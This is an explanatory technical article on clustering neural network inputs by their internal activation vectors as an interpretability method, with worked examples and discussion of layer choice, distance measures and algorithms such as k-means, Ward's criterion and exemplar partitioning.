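# Clustering inputs by shared internal representation as an interpretability method

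## What it means to group inputs by internal representation

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers between receiving an input and producing an output. Clustering inputs by internal representation is one way to find out what those numbers represent. A researcher runs a large set of inputs through a trained network, records the numbers at some intermediate stage for each input, groups inputs with similar numbers, and looks for what the members of each group share. The method is part of interpretability, the study of what networks have learned and how they arrive at their outputs. It requires no labels, so it can reveal categories that nobody thought to look for.

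Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers from the layer before, computes weighted sums of them, and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list a layer produces for an input is that input's activation vector at that layer. A list of 150 numbers is also a point in a 150-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, so inputs can be near each other or far apart. An input can be an image, a patch of an image, a whole prompt, or a single token (a word or piece of a word) in its context.

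Transformers, the design behind most current language models, keep a separate vector for every token, and each layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as a shared channel. Attention modules add information from other tokens to it, and MLP blocks add what they compute from that token alone. A researcher can take activation vectors from the residual stream or from inside an MLP.

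### One table, two ways to read it

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a researcher records its activity for five input words. The result is a table with one row per word and one column per neuron. The numbers below are invented, and the last column shows how they came about.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Made up of |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 4 | 0 | animal |
| cats | 5 | 1 | animal + plural |
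| van | 0 | 4 | vehicle |
| trucks | 1 | 5 | vehicle + plural |
| the | 0 | 0 | none of these |

"Animal" contributes (4, 0) to a row, "vehicle" contributes (0, 4), and "plural" contributes (1, 1).

An input-centric method compares rows. The straight-line distance between *dog* and *cats* is about 1.4, and between *dog* and *van* it is about 5.7. An algorithm that groups nearby rows will therefore put *dog* and *cats* in one cluster, *van* and *trucks* in another, and *the* by itself. A person can then label the first two clusters animals and vehicles without having to work out what neuron 1 does.

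A feature-centric method starts from the columns. Neuron 1 is most active on *cats* and *dog*, so it looks like an animal neuron, but it also responds a little to *trucks*. The last column of the table explains this response by showing each row as a sum of directions, one of which is "plural" and involves both neurons.

With both methods, a person reads a group of inputs and looks for what they share, but the methods form the groups differently. Clustering treats each row as a whole and usually puts each input in one group, so *cats* goes with the animals and the grouping doesn't show that it is plural. Splitting a row into a sum of directions can record both facts about *cats*, but somebody has to find the directions first, and in a real network nobody supplies the last column.

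### Neurons, directions and features

A neuron is a single unit of the network whose weighted sum passes through the nonlinear function on its own. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, use the word for the units in the middle of a transformer's MLPs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, likewise keep it for columns that the architecture makes special. The residual stream has no such columns. One could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have a model with exactly the same outputs and entirely different columns, so its columns are better called coordinates. The rotation would leave the straight-line distance between any two rows unchanged, which is a real advantage of comparing rows. (Stretching the space can be undone in the same way, and stretching does change distances. The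 choice of distance therefore still matters.)

A direction is a fixed pattern across the columns, such as "equal parts of neuron 1 and neuron 2". Multiplying a row and the pattern entry by entry and adding up the products measures how strongly the row points along the direction. A neuron is a direction whose pattern has one nonzero entry.

A feature is a property of inputs that the network represents, such as being plural or being written in French. Elhage and colleagues found the term hard to define. They settled loosely on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they concede that this is slightly circular. A broader definition that counts any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures of cats and cars, while one limited to properties people understand would exclude those that a protein-folding network has discovered but chemists have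 not yet named.

Most researchers model a feature as a direction. Under this view, called the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its feature's strength on that input. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found features that no single direction captures.

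Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The table above is a small case, with three features in two columns. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another, so they interfere. Adding the two neurons together to measure "plural" gives 6 for *cats* and *trucks*, but it also gives 4 for *dog* and *van*. No weighted sum plus a constant will yield 1 for the two plurals and 0 for the other three words. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, makes this possible if we add the neurons and subtract 4 before applying it, then halve the result. However, this method would also give 0 for a word that was plural and nothing else, because its row would be (1, 1).

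Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They trained small networks to store five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so the overlap between their directions rarely causes errors. Large layers have far more room for this, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

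Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, although it became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, and persuaded much of the field to stop reading neurons directly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that feature directions at right angles to each other also produce polysemantic neurons if they aren't aligned with the neuron axes. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the classic examples from image models were misread, and estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or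 fewer of the cases they sampled, although their test would not detect a neuron with different functions on different inputs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

The standard tool for undoing it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns a dictionary of directions from the activation vectors themselves. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder multiplies each entry of z by the matching dictionary direction and adds up the results to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. In the basic version, training minimises

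‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. An ideal SAE for the five words would replace the two neuron columns with three columns for animal, vehicle and plural. The researcher would then read down each new column to see which inputs activate it.

Researchers now also disagree about how much SAEs improve on neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as SAEs do.

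### Elman's word predictor

Elman (1990) compared rows before any of this work. It trained a small network to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences, then grouped the words by the activity they produced inside the network. A program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29. Each word was entered as a list of 31 bits with one bit switched on, a different bit for each word, so the inputs for *cat* and *dog* were no more alike than those for *cat* and *smash*. The network's 150 hidden units received the current word and a copy of their own activity from the previous step.

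After six passes through the sentences, Elman froze the weights, ran the stream through once more and saved the hidden activity at every word. This gave a table of about 27,000 rows and 150 columns. He averaged the rows for each word, which left 29 rows, and built a tree in which similar words join low down and similar groups join higher up. Verbs formed one main branch and nouns the other. The verbs divided by whether they always, sometimes or never took a direct object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, then into humans, animals, food and breakable things. Nobody had given the network these categories. It had only the order of the words, and a word's category helps predict the next word.

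The averaging is a weak point, as Elman acknowledges in a footnote crediting Tony Plate. Hidden activity depends heavily on the preceding words, and nouns of one kind tend to follow the same words, so their averages could be similar even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman therefore clustered all of the roughly 27,000 rows without averaging. The large branches stayed the same and no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch, so the tree is not an artifact of averaging. This result does not show how much of the tree is due to training. The natural check would be to cluster an untrained network in the same way, but Elman reports no such comparison.

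Elman also gave the frozen network an invented word, *zog*, wherever *man* could occur, and *zog* took *man*'s place in the tree. So the grouping follows how a word is used, even when the network has never seen the word before. But Plate's concern applies here too, because *zog* and *man* had the same contexts by design and Elman again clustered averages.

Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) clustered hidden activity before Elman did. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, they trained the same kind of network on strings from a small artificial grammar and found that its hidden activity carried information about the whole path through the grammar, to the extent that the path mattered for prediction. But Elman's paper stated the reason for working with whole rows, because each unit in his networks took part in representing many things and the activity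 of a single unit might mean nothing in isolation.

### From similar vectors to similar processing

A cluster is a group of inputs whose internal representations are close together. To infer from it how the network works, a researcher has to assume that the network processes similarly represented inputs in similar ways. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) explicitly call this a hypothesis in *Cluster Paths*. Their method clusters an image classifier's activation vectors at several layers and describes each image by the sequence of clusters it falls into. They suppose that two images with the same sequence pass through the same intermediate concepts and are processed similarly.

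In a simple layered network, later layers receive only the activation vector, so two inputs with identical vectors must get identical outputs. In a transformer, later layers also draw on the vectors of other tokens, so identical vectors at one token don't guarantee identical outputs. In practice, the vectors in a group are similar but not identical, and the rest of the network may amplify a small difference. *Dog* and *cats* are neighbours in the table, but a model predicting "barks" or "bark" depends on the small difference that the clustering ignored.

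Kroeger and Bindschaedler have some evidence for their view. On a task with five hair colours, a simple model that saw only an image's sequence of clusters matched the network with a faithfulness score of 90%. But they deliberately start from layers whose activity already separates the classes, so one would expect the clusters to predict the output. The result is weaker evidence about layers further from the decision.

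*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that provides the best evidence for caution. A small network learned to output two independent yes-or-no properties of its input. The easy property can be computed with a weighted sum, while the hard one is highly nonlinear. The network got both right on every test input. In the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation between activation vectors and the hard one for about 5%. When these vectors are plotted along their main axes of variation, the inputs fall into clear groups by the easy property, and the hard one has no visible influence. A researcher who relied on those groups would miss that the network also computes the hard property.

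This gives feature-centric methods less of an advantage than it appears to. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the study behind that experiment, notes that autoencoders learn by reducing squared reconstruction error, so they also favour whatever varies most.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) compare whole networks instead of inputs. They show mathematically that two-layer linear networks can have similar representations but compute different functions, or compute the same function with different representations. They also found that networks that withstand noise in their weights have to use representations specific to the task. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data that stay encrypted, so that the visible pattern of the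 numbers gives almost no clue to the calculation.

Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation if one can reliably read the information from it and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. The hard property in their experiment passes both tests, even though no visible cluster corresponds to it. They do not conclude that studying representations is hopeless.

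## Choosing the layer, the position and the distance

Before clustering, a researcher has to choose a layer, which tokens to take activation vectors from, and how to measure the distance between vectors. These choices largely determine what the inputs in each cluster have in common. The same exam questions can cluster by subject at one layer and by answer at another, and neither grouping is a mistake.

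### The layer

A language model first looks up each token in a table of vectors. At that point every occurrence of *bank* has the same vector, apart from any marker of its position, so inputs can be grouped by little except the token itself. After the last layer, the model scores each possible next token by comparing the final vector with a stored vector for that token. Training therefore gives similar final vectors to contexts that call for the same next word. *LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two sentences that end in "done", one about a merger and the other about an operation. Their final-layer vectors just before that word may be close together, although the sentences have little else in common.

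Clusters from early layers mostly follow surface form. *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues, 2022) compared clusters from seven models with a large set of human-defined categories. Lexical categories such as shared affixes dominated the lower layers, while grammatical ones showed up better in the middle and higher layers. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) also reports many lexical clusters in the early layers of models trained on program code, such as variable names ending in 1 (*tab1*, *sum1*).

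In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) tracked clusters through all the layers of several models. They used 9,181 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and took the vector at the last token of each prompt, where the model has to answer A, B, C or D. They measured how well the clusters matched the subjects and the answer letters with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

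When five solved examples preceded each question, the clusters in the early layers of Llama3-8b, an open model from Meta, matched the subjects with an ARI of 0.82. In 75 of the 77 clusters at layer 4, more than 80% of the members came from a single subject, and related subjects such as medicine and biology lay near each other. After layer 16, halfway through the network, the number of clusters fell to between 10 and 20.

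Answer clusters appeared in the second half, but not in every case. After Doimo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on exam questions, more than 70% of the questions sat in four or five large clusters between layers 20 and 30, and over 90% of the questions in these clusters had their cluster's most common answer letter. The original model, with five examples in the prompt, did about as well on the exam, yet its late clusters barely matched the letters (ARI below 0.05). The larger Llama3-70b reached an ARI of 0.35 to 0.40 without fine-tuning. Doimo and colleagues point out that a model can put a vector on the correct side of the boundary between A and B without moving it far from that boundary, which leaves no gap for a clustering algorithm to find.

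The subject result also needs careful interpretation. The pool has only five solved examples per subject, so if each prompt draws on its own subject's pool, all the five-example prompts in a subject contain the same five questions. That shared text could account for part of the grouping. With no examples in the prompt, the ARI with subjects stayed below 0.27.

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) instead clustered 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia sentences at every layer of nine models. They had a language model label the clusters from two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Syntactic clusters stayed common through the first half of Llama and the first two thirds of Qwen, then gave way to clusters that mixed syntax and meaning. Clusters that reflected both the current token and the next one became more frequent towards the last layers, but they made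 up only 6.6% of all clusters in Llama and 3.7% in Qwen, and no cluster reflected the next token alone. So the rule that late layers group inputs by output fits running text much less well than it fits the end of an exam question, where the only acceptable outputs are four letters.

Some information about the output is already present in the early layers. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a learned linear correction that recovers the model's final choice of token from layer 1 about 20% of the time, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. But like the hard property in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, this early information may contribute too little to the distances to shape the clusters.

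A fixed rule such as "take the layer two thirds of the way up" doesn't carry over well between models. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B at about one third and two thirds of their depth. As the space was divided more finely, Gemma's regions increasingly centred on particular tokens, while most of Llama's still covered broad themes even at 32,000 regions. Groupings can also change abruptly from one layer to the next. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserted a concept into a model's activity at one of ten positions in a prompt and plotted the vectors at the final token. At one layer the vectors largely overlapped, and at the next they formed a separate cluster for each position.

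A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a known property from the vectors, can be a poor guide to which layer to cluster. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) took image classifiers that had learned only broad categories and tried to recover the narrower categories inside them. Probe accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, but cluster quality went up and down. It is better to cluster several layers and compare the results. Kroeger and Bindschaedler, for instance, take every *n*th layer of a large vision model.

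### The position

In a left-to-right model, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole prompt. Clustering last-token vectors shows how the model's state just before it responds differs between prompts. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) used this approach to compare 1,176 harmful requests with 1,176 harmless ones.

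The drawback is that the model uses the last token's representation to predict the next token, and the last token may be only a full stop. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) attributes the last token's poorer results in capturing a text's language to punctuation and position. Putting every prompt in the same chat format, as Rumbelow did, helps because all the prompts then end in the same token.

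Taking the vector at every token is suited to finding out what kinds of state occur in a layer. Each input is then a token in its context, and one prompt can contribute a hundred points to a hundred different clusters. Rumbelow used this approach to build general-purpose maps of activation space from a large collection of public text. The clusters will often reflect words and grammar, as they did for Specht and colleagues. A researcher who wants to describe whole prompts then has to combine the results for individual tokens, for example by counting what share of a prompt's tokens falls in each cluster.

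An average over all the tokens brings out properties that run through the whole text, such as its language, and dilutes anything that only a few tokens carry. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compares this average with the last token and with max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens. The last token worked best for detecting environmental content, and max pooling for social and governance content, so the best choice depends on the property being detected.

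Results also depend on whether the tokens come from the prompt or from the model's reply. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene described in a caption, and checked whether captions of similar-looking images had similar vectors. Averaging the vectors of 128 generated tokens worked better than using any single one. Averaging over the prompt gave no such gain and scored 0.184, against 0.410 for the generated text. One reason is that the vectors for early prompt tokens are computed without the text that follows, so the average mixes vectors based on very different amounts of context.

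The best layer also depends on the position. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compares how models relate words in psychological tests with how similar the words' activation vectors are. When the prompt asked about a word's meaning, the two agreed best in the early to middle layers. Averaging a word's vectors over many natural contexts moved the best layer later, so a layer chosen for one kind of vector may not suit another.

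### Euclidean distance or cosine

Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance ‖u − v‖ used for the five words earlier. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only directions:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity.

If features are directions, a vector's direction shows which features are present and its length shows how strongly. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) objects to Euclidean distance because it mixes the two, and because vectors in the residual stream grow longer with depth as each layer adds to them. The design of many current models is another reason to avoid Euclidean distance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that each attention module or MLP block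 in the Llama family first rescales its input to a fixed length, so the original length doesn't affect the module's output. Length still has some effect, because adding the same vector changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Nguyen and Kornblith found that rescaling vectors to length 1 improved their clusters of images.

When all vectors are rescaled to length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity agree on which pairs are closest, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v). The choice between them therefore depends on whether vector length should affect the clustering.

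### The shared offset

A serious weakness of cosine is that it measures angles from the origin. Activation vectors usually share a large common component, so they all point in roughly the same direction.

Take the points (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is (100 − 1)/101, or about 0.98, which makes them look almost identical. Their mean is (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. The Euclidean distance is 2 both times, since moving every point by the same amount doesn't change the distances between them. (Two points always end up opposite each other when one subtracts their own mean, so a real mean has to come from a large sample.)

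Real models have this kind of offset. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives an average vector for each vocabulary item and the centre of these averages. In the last layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the centre is 379 units from the origin, and a typical item's average is only about 0.3 times that distance from the centre. If the averages deviate from the centre in unrelated directions, any two will have a cosine similarity of about 0.92. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.75 between random text activations in the middle layers of a model that handles text and images, and 0.65 between random text and image activations.

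Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, compare activations that share a large offset to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all appear in nearly the same direction however far apart they are. They ran k-means, an algorithm that represents each cluster by its centroid, on activations from the small language model Pythia-160m. The average cosine between centroids was 0.362 before they subtracted the mean and 0.002 after. This drop is largely arithmetic, because deviations from a mean cancel out. It shows how much of the similarity came from the offset, but the remaining distances may still not be meaningful.

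Checking whether centring helps requires something outside the network to compare with. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tests a model's representations of 169 demographic groups against survey data. Centring raised the correlation over all pairs of groups from 0.185 to 0.301. But the study needed to compare groups of the same type, and there centring lowered the correlation for all three types tested, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375. The researchers therefore left the vectors uncentred. Centring is a sensible default with cosine similarity, but it can improve an overall score while worsening the comparisons that matter.

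Rumbelow's exemplar partitioning, a clustering method that the next section explains, both centres and normalises. It replaces each activation vector a with

φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

and then uses cosine distance. Here μ is the centre. To find it, Rumbelow rescales a sample of vectors to length 1, averages them, and rescales the average to length 1 again. This gives a direction, which Rumbelow then multiplies by the average projection of the original vectors onto it. For the two points above, the result is (10, 0), the same as the ordinary mean. In real data the direction of μ depends less on a few very long vectors than the direction of the ordinary mean does.

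φ maps a vector that barely differs from the centre, such as (10, 0.01), to the same point as (10, 1), so it may magnify noise for inputs near the centre. Rumbelow describes cosine as a natural first choice and leaves the comparison with other distances to future work.

### A few dominant coordinates

Centring removes a coordinate's large average, but a coordinate that varies far more than the rest can still determine the clusters. The points (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) already have mean (0, 0), yet any sensible algorithm that produces two clusters will split them by the first coordinate alone.

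Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found this pattern in GPT-2 and three other language models, and called such coordinates "rogue dimensions". Cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 supplied more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. When they removed the largest coordinate in layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained under 5% of the variation in the old ones. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

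Timkey and van Schijndel found that the coordinates that dominated cosine did not dominate the model's predictions. They tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how much the predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine also correlated strongly with a token's position and with punctuation. When they standardised the vectors, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, cosine agreed better with human judgments of word similarity. Standardising turns the four points above into the corners of a square, where both coordinates count equally.

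Brzozowski and Chung argue against the division because its result depends on the choice of coordinates, which is arbitrary in the residual stream. That is right in principle, but in practice the rogue dimensions line up with single coordinates, which is why the division works on them. The effect may also be negligible. In *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how models represent words, standardising changed the part-of-speech measurements of three small models by at most 0.002. It is easy to cluster with and without standardising and see whether the groups change.

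Some tokens also have extreme activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found enormous values in just two coordinates of LLaMA2-7B, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. It also found that these values arise in the first few layers, disappear near the end, and give the affected tokens nearly constant vectors in between. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that activations at such tokens can be hundreds or even thousands of times larger than at others. If a researcher clusters every token, the affected tokens will form a tight cluster that has nothing to do with meaning.

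The problem is worse for averages. Suppose the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as a typical one. It adds 20 typical lengths to the average of a 50-token prompt but only 10 to that of a 100-token prompt, so clustering the averages could group prompts by length. Leaving those tokens out of the average prevents this.

### How a wrong choice shows

The most obvious sign of a problem is one cluster that contains most of the inputs. Rumbelow ran into this when representing each cluster by a running mean. As a cluster grew, its mean drifted towards the mean of all the activations, so still more of them joined it, and the result was "massive degenerate regions". Uncentred cosine can have the same effect. If the algorithm's threshold for joining inputs is a cosine of 0.9 and nearly all pairs exceed it, almost every input will join the first cluster.

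But a giant cluster can appear without an error. In the last layers of Llama3-8b with five examples in the prompt, Doimo and colleagues found a single cluster with 70% of the questions, and they say the model's uncertainty can produce such a cluster. Checking the average cosine between random inputs helps to distinguish this case from an error. *Lost in State Space* (2026) gives an extreme example from Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Ten sentences on unrelated topics, including cats, quantum mechanics and pizza, had final states with an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the same model's token outputs instead gave 0.453, with clear differences between sentences, so the problem was which vectors the researchers had read out.

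Other mistakes produce clusters that look normal. Tabulating cluster membership against token position, prompt length and last token will reveal many of them. If a cluster consists of prompts that end in a question mark, the researcher should change the position or the layer before trying to interpret the clusters. Timkey and van Schijndel's test also works here. The researcher deletes the largest coordinate, clusters again, and counts how many inputs change groups.

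## Forming the clusters

Once the researcher has chosen the vectors and the distance measure, an algorithm sets the boundaries between clusters. Almost any algorithm will find groups separated by wide gaps, but when the vectors spread out without clear gaps, the result depends on the assumptions about cluster shape and size built into the algorithm.

### K-means

K-means divides the vectors into k clusters, with k chosen in advance. It tries to minimise the total squared distance between the vectors and the centroids of their clusters:

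J = Σⱼ Σ ‖x − cⱼ‖²

Here cⱼ is the centroid of cluster j, and the inner sum runs over the vectors x in that cluster.

Finding the lowest possible J is computationally hard even for points in a plane, so in practice the algorithm starts with k provisional centroids and improves them by alternating between two steps. It assigns every vector to the nearest centroid, then moves each centroid to the mean of the vectors assigned to it. Neither step can increase J, so the assignments eventually stop changing.

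Suppose there are six points, with A (0, 0), B (0, 2) and C (2, 1) on the left and D (6, 1), E (8, 0) and F (8, 2) on the right. Suppose also that k is 2 and the algorithm starts with centroids at A and C. B's squared distance is 4 to A and 5 to C, so B joins A. D, E and F join C. The centroids then move to the means of the two groups, (0, 1) and (6, 1), which completes the first round and reduces J from 94 to 28.

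In the second round, C's squared distance is 4 from (0, 1) and 16 from (6, 1), so C changes groups. The centroids move to (0.67, 1) and (7.33, 1), J falls to 9.33, and no point changes groups after that.

K-means can get stuck on a poor clustering if its starting centroids are badly placed. For example, if the points are the corners of a rectangle, (0, 0), (4, 0), (0, 2) and (4, 2), and the starting centroids are (2, 0) and (2, 2), k-means pairs the two bottom corners and the two top corners, then stops immediately with J = 16. Pairing the two left corners and the two right corners would give J = 4. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from several random starts and keep the result with the lowest J.

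*To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), a study that groups word occurrences by meaning, notes that k-means, unlike some other methods, assumes clusters are nearly spherical and contain similar numbers of points. The assumption of round clusters comes from the k-means objective J, which penalises distance equally in every direction.

A one-dimensional example shows the preference for balanced clusters. Eleven points lie at the integers from 0 to 10, and a twelfth lies at 14. Putting the twelfth point in its own cluster gives a J of 110, while splitting the points between 5 and 6 gives 57.5. The second division is therefore better by the k-means criterion, even though the widest gap is between 10 and 14.

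A few words are extremely common and most are rare. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) compares algorithms that sort segments of language into word types without labels. K-means tended to produce clusters of similar size, and methods that build clusters from the bottom up recovered the word types better in all three languages tested. If a layer's states are as unevenly distributed as the words that produce them, k-means may split a common state into several clusters and lump rare ones together.

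### Splitting clusters recursively

K-means compares every vector with every centroid in every round, which becomes slow when k is large. A recursive version avoids most of these comparisons by making a few large clusters and then running k-means again inside each one. It also produces a tree, so a researcher can look at the same data at several levels of detail.

One such tree maps layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The data were residual-stream vectors for nearly 25 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding the first token of each document. The tree was built from a random sample of one million of these vectors, centred and rescaled to length 1. Ordinary k-means first divided the sample into 64 clusters. Five rounds of splitting each cluster in two then produced 2,048 clusters. Each split used only the vectors in the cluster being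 split.

One of the 64 clusters consisted of nouns. Its first split separated physical things from social and abstract ones, and the next produced clusters of objects, spaces, groups and concepts. But a cluster of verbs split less sensibly, with *is*, *was*, *are* and *be* on both sides. With k set to 2, the algorithm has to split every cluster in two, whether or not it contains two kinds of thing.

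At the finest level, several clusters consisted of the word *in*. One contained *in* after a verb, another in medical text, and a third at the start of a sentence. These uses differ, but *in* is also very common, so the preference for balanced clusters may explain why it has so many clusters.

If an early split separates two similar vectors, a recursive algorithm can't reunite them later. The Qwen procedure partly avoided this problem in its last step, which assigned each of the 25 million vectors to the nearest of the 2,048 final centroids, regardless of the tree. A token can therefore end up in a branch whose top-level centroid isn't the closest to it.

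### Agglomerative clustering and Ward's criterion

Agglomerative clustering starts with every vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until it reaches a chosen number or only one remains. The merges form a tree like the one Elman drew for his 29 words.

The algorithm needs a rule for picking the next pair. Ward's criterion picks the pair whose merger increases J the least. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B members and centroids c_A and c_B, the increase is

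Δ = (n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)) ‖c_A − c_B‖²

In the six-point example, merging A with B raises J by 2, and so does merging E with F. These are the two smallest increases, so these mergers come first. Adding C to A and B then raises J by 2.67, as does adding D to E and F. J is now 9.33, the same value that k-means reached. Merging the two remaining clusters would raise it by another 66.7, and this jump strongly suggests that the data contain two groups.

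*On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (2022) uses Ward's criterion to cluster the vectors of words in context, merging clusters until a preset number remains. A researcher can instead limit the distance between merged clusters and let that limit determine the number of clusters. *To Word Senses and Beyond* describes this version. According to the paper, agglomerative clustering makes no assumption about the shape of the data.

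Hierarchical clustering with Ward's merging rule favours compact, round clusters, as k-means does, because it minimises the same J, one merger at a time. It also somewhat favours clusters of similar size. Merging two single vectors a distance d apart raises J by 0.5d², while merging two clusters of 100 vectors whose centroids are equally far apart raises it by 50d². The algorithm therefore delays merging large clusters. A researcher who expects long groups or groups of very uneven size should check which merging rule the algorithm uses.

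The main obstacle is the time and memory needed by the standard algorithm, agglomerative clustering, which has to compare every pair of vectors. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, using 2,048-dimensional vectors from a Qwen model. Agglomerative clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens it used 229 gigabytes of memory, and it failed on anything larger. Storing the distances alone would take 160 gigabytes at eight bytes each, since 200,000 vectors form about 20 billion pairs. K-means handled 500,000 tokens in about seven minutes.

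Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, also looked for alternatives because the computation required restricts the method to small datasets. Another solution is to cluster fewer tokens. The procedure in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) drops words occurring fewer than five times, keeps at most 20 occurrences of each remaining word, and then forms 400 clusters using Ward's criterion. This sampling stops common words from dominating, but it hides what the model does with rare ones, and cluster sizes no longer reflect how often a state occurs.

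Yu and colleagues propose a learned alternative that is closer to k-means. A small encoder transforms each vector, and the method replaces the result with the nearest entry in a fixed-size list called a codebook. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original vector from that entry. During training, each entry moves gradually towards the average of the encoded vectors it replaces, much as a centroid does in k-means. The method never compares pairs of tokens, and its memory use rose only from 1.9 to 2.5 gigabytes between 10,000 and 500,000 tokens. However, the clusters depend on distances between encoded vectors, which may differ from distances in the network's own activation space.

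### Exemplar partitioning

K-means and Ward's criterion represent a cluster by its centroid, which may be a vector that the network never produces. Exemplar partitioning represents each region by an observed activation vector, and it takes a distance threshold rather than a number of clusters.

The method is based on leader clustering, an old algorithm that processes vectors one at a time. If a new vector is within the threshold of any existing exemplar, it joins the nearest exemplar's region. Otherwise it becomes the exemplar of a new region. Exemplars never move, which prevents the drift that produced giant regions when Rumbelow tried running means instead. The method still records the mean of each region's members for later use.

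Rumbelow's method takes a percentile, p, instead of a fixed threshold, which would be hard to carry from one layer to another because typical distances differ. It samples batches of vectors, centres and rescales them, and measures the distances between pairs within each batch. The threshold is the p-th percentile of these distances, averaged over the batches. With p = 10, about one pair in ten is closer than the threshold. A smaller p gives a lower threshold and more regions.

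Rumbelow calls the finished set of regions a dictionary. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the number of regions grew quickly as p fell:

| Percentile p | Regions | Vectors read before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 203 | 344,064 |
| 8 | 325 | 475,136 |
| 4 | 1,193 | 1,015,808 |
| 2 | 5,129 | 5,029,888 |
| 1 | 20,295 | 15,089,664 |

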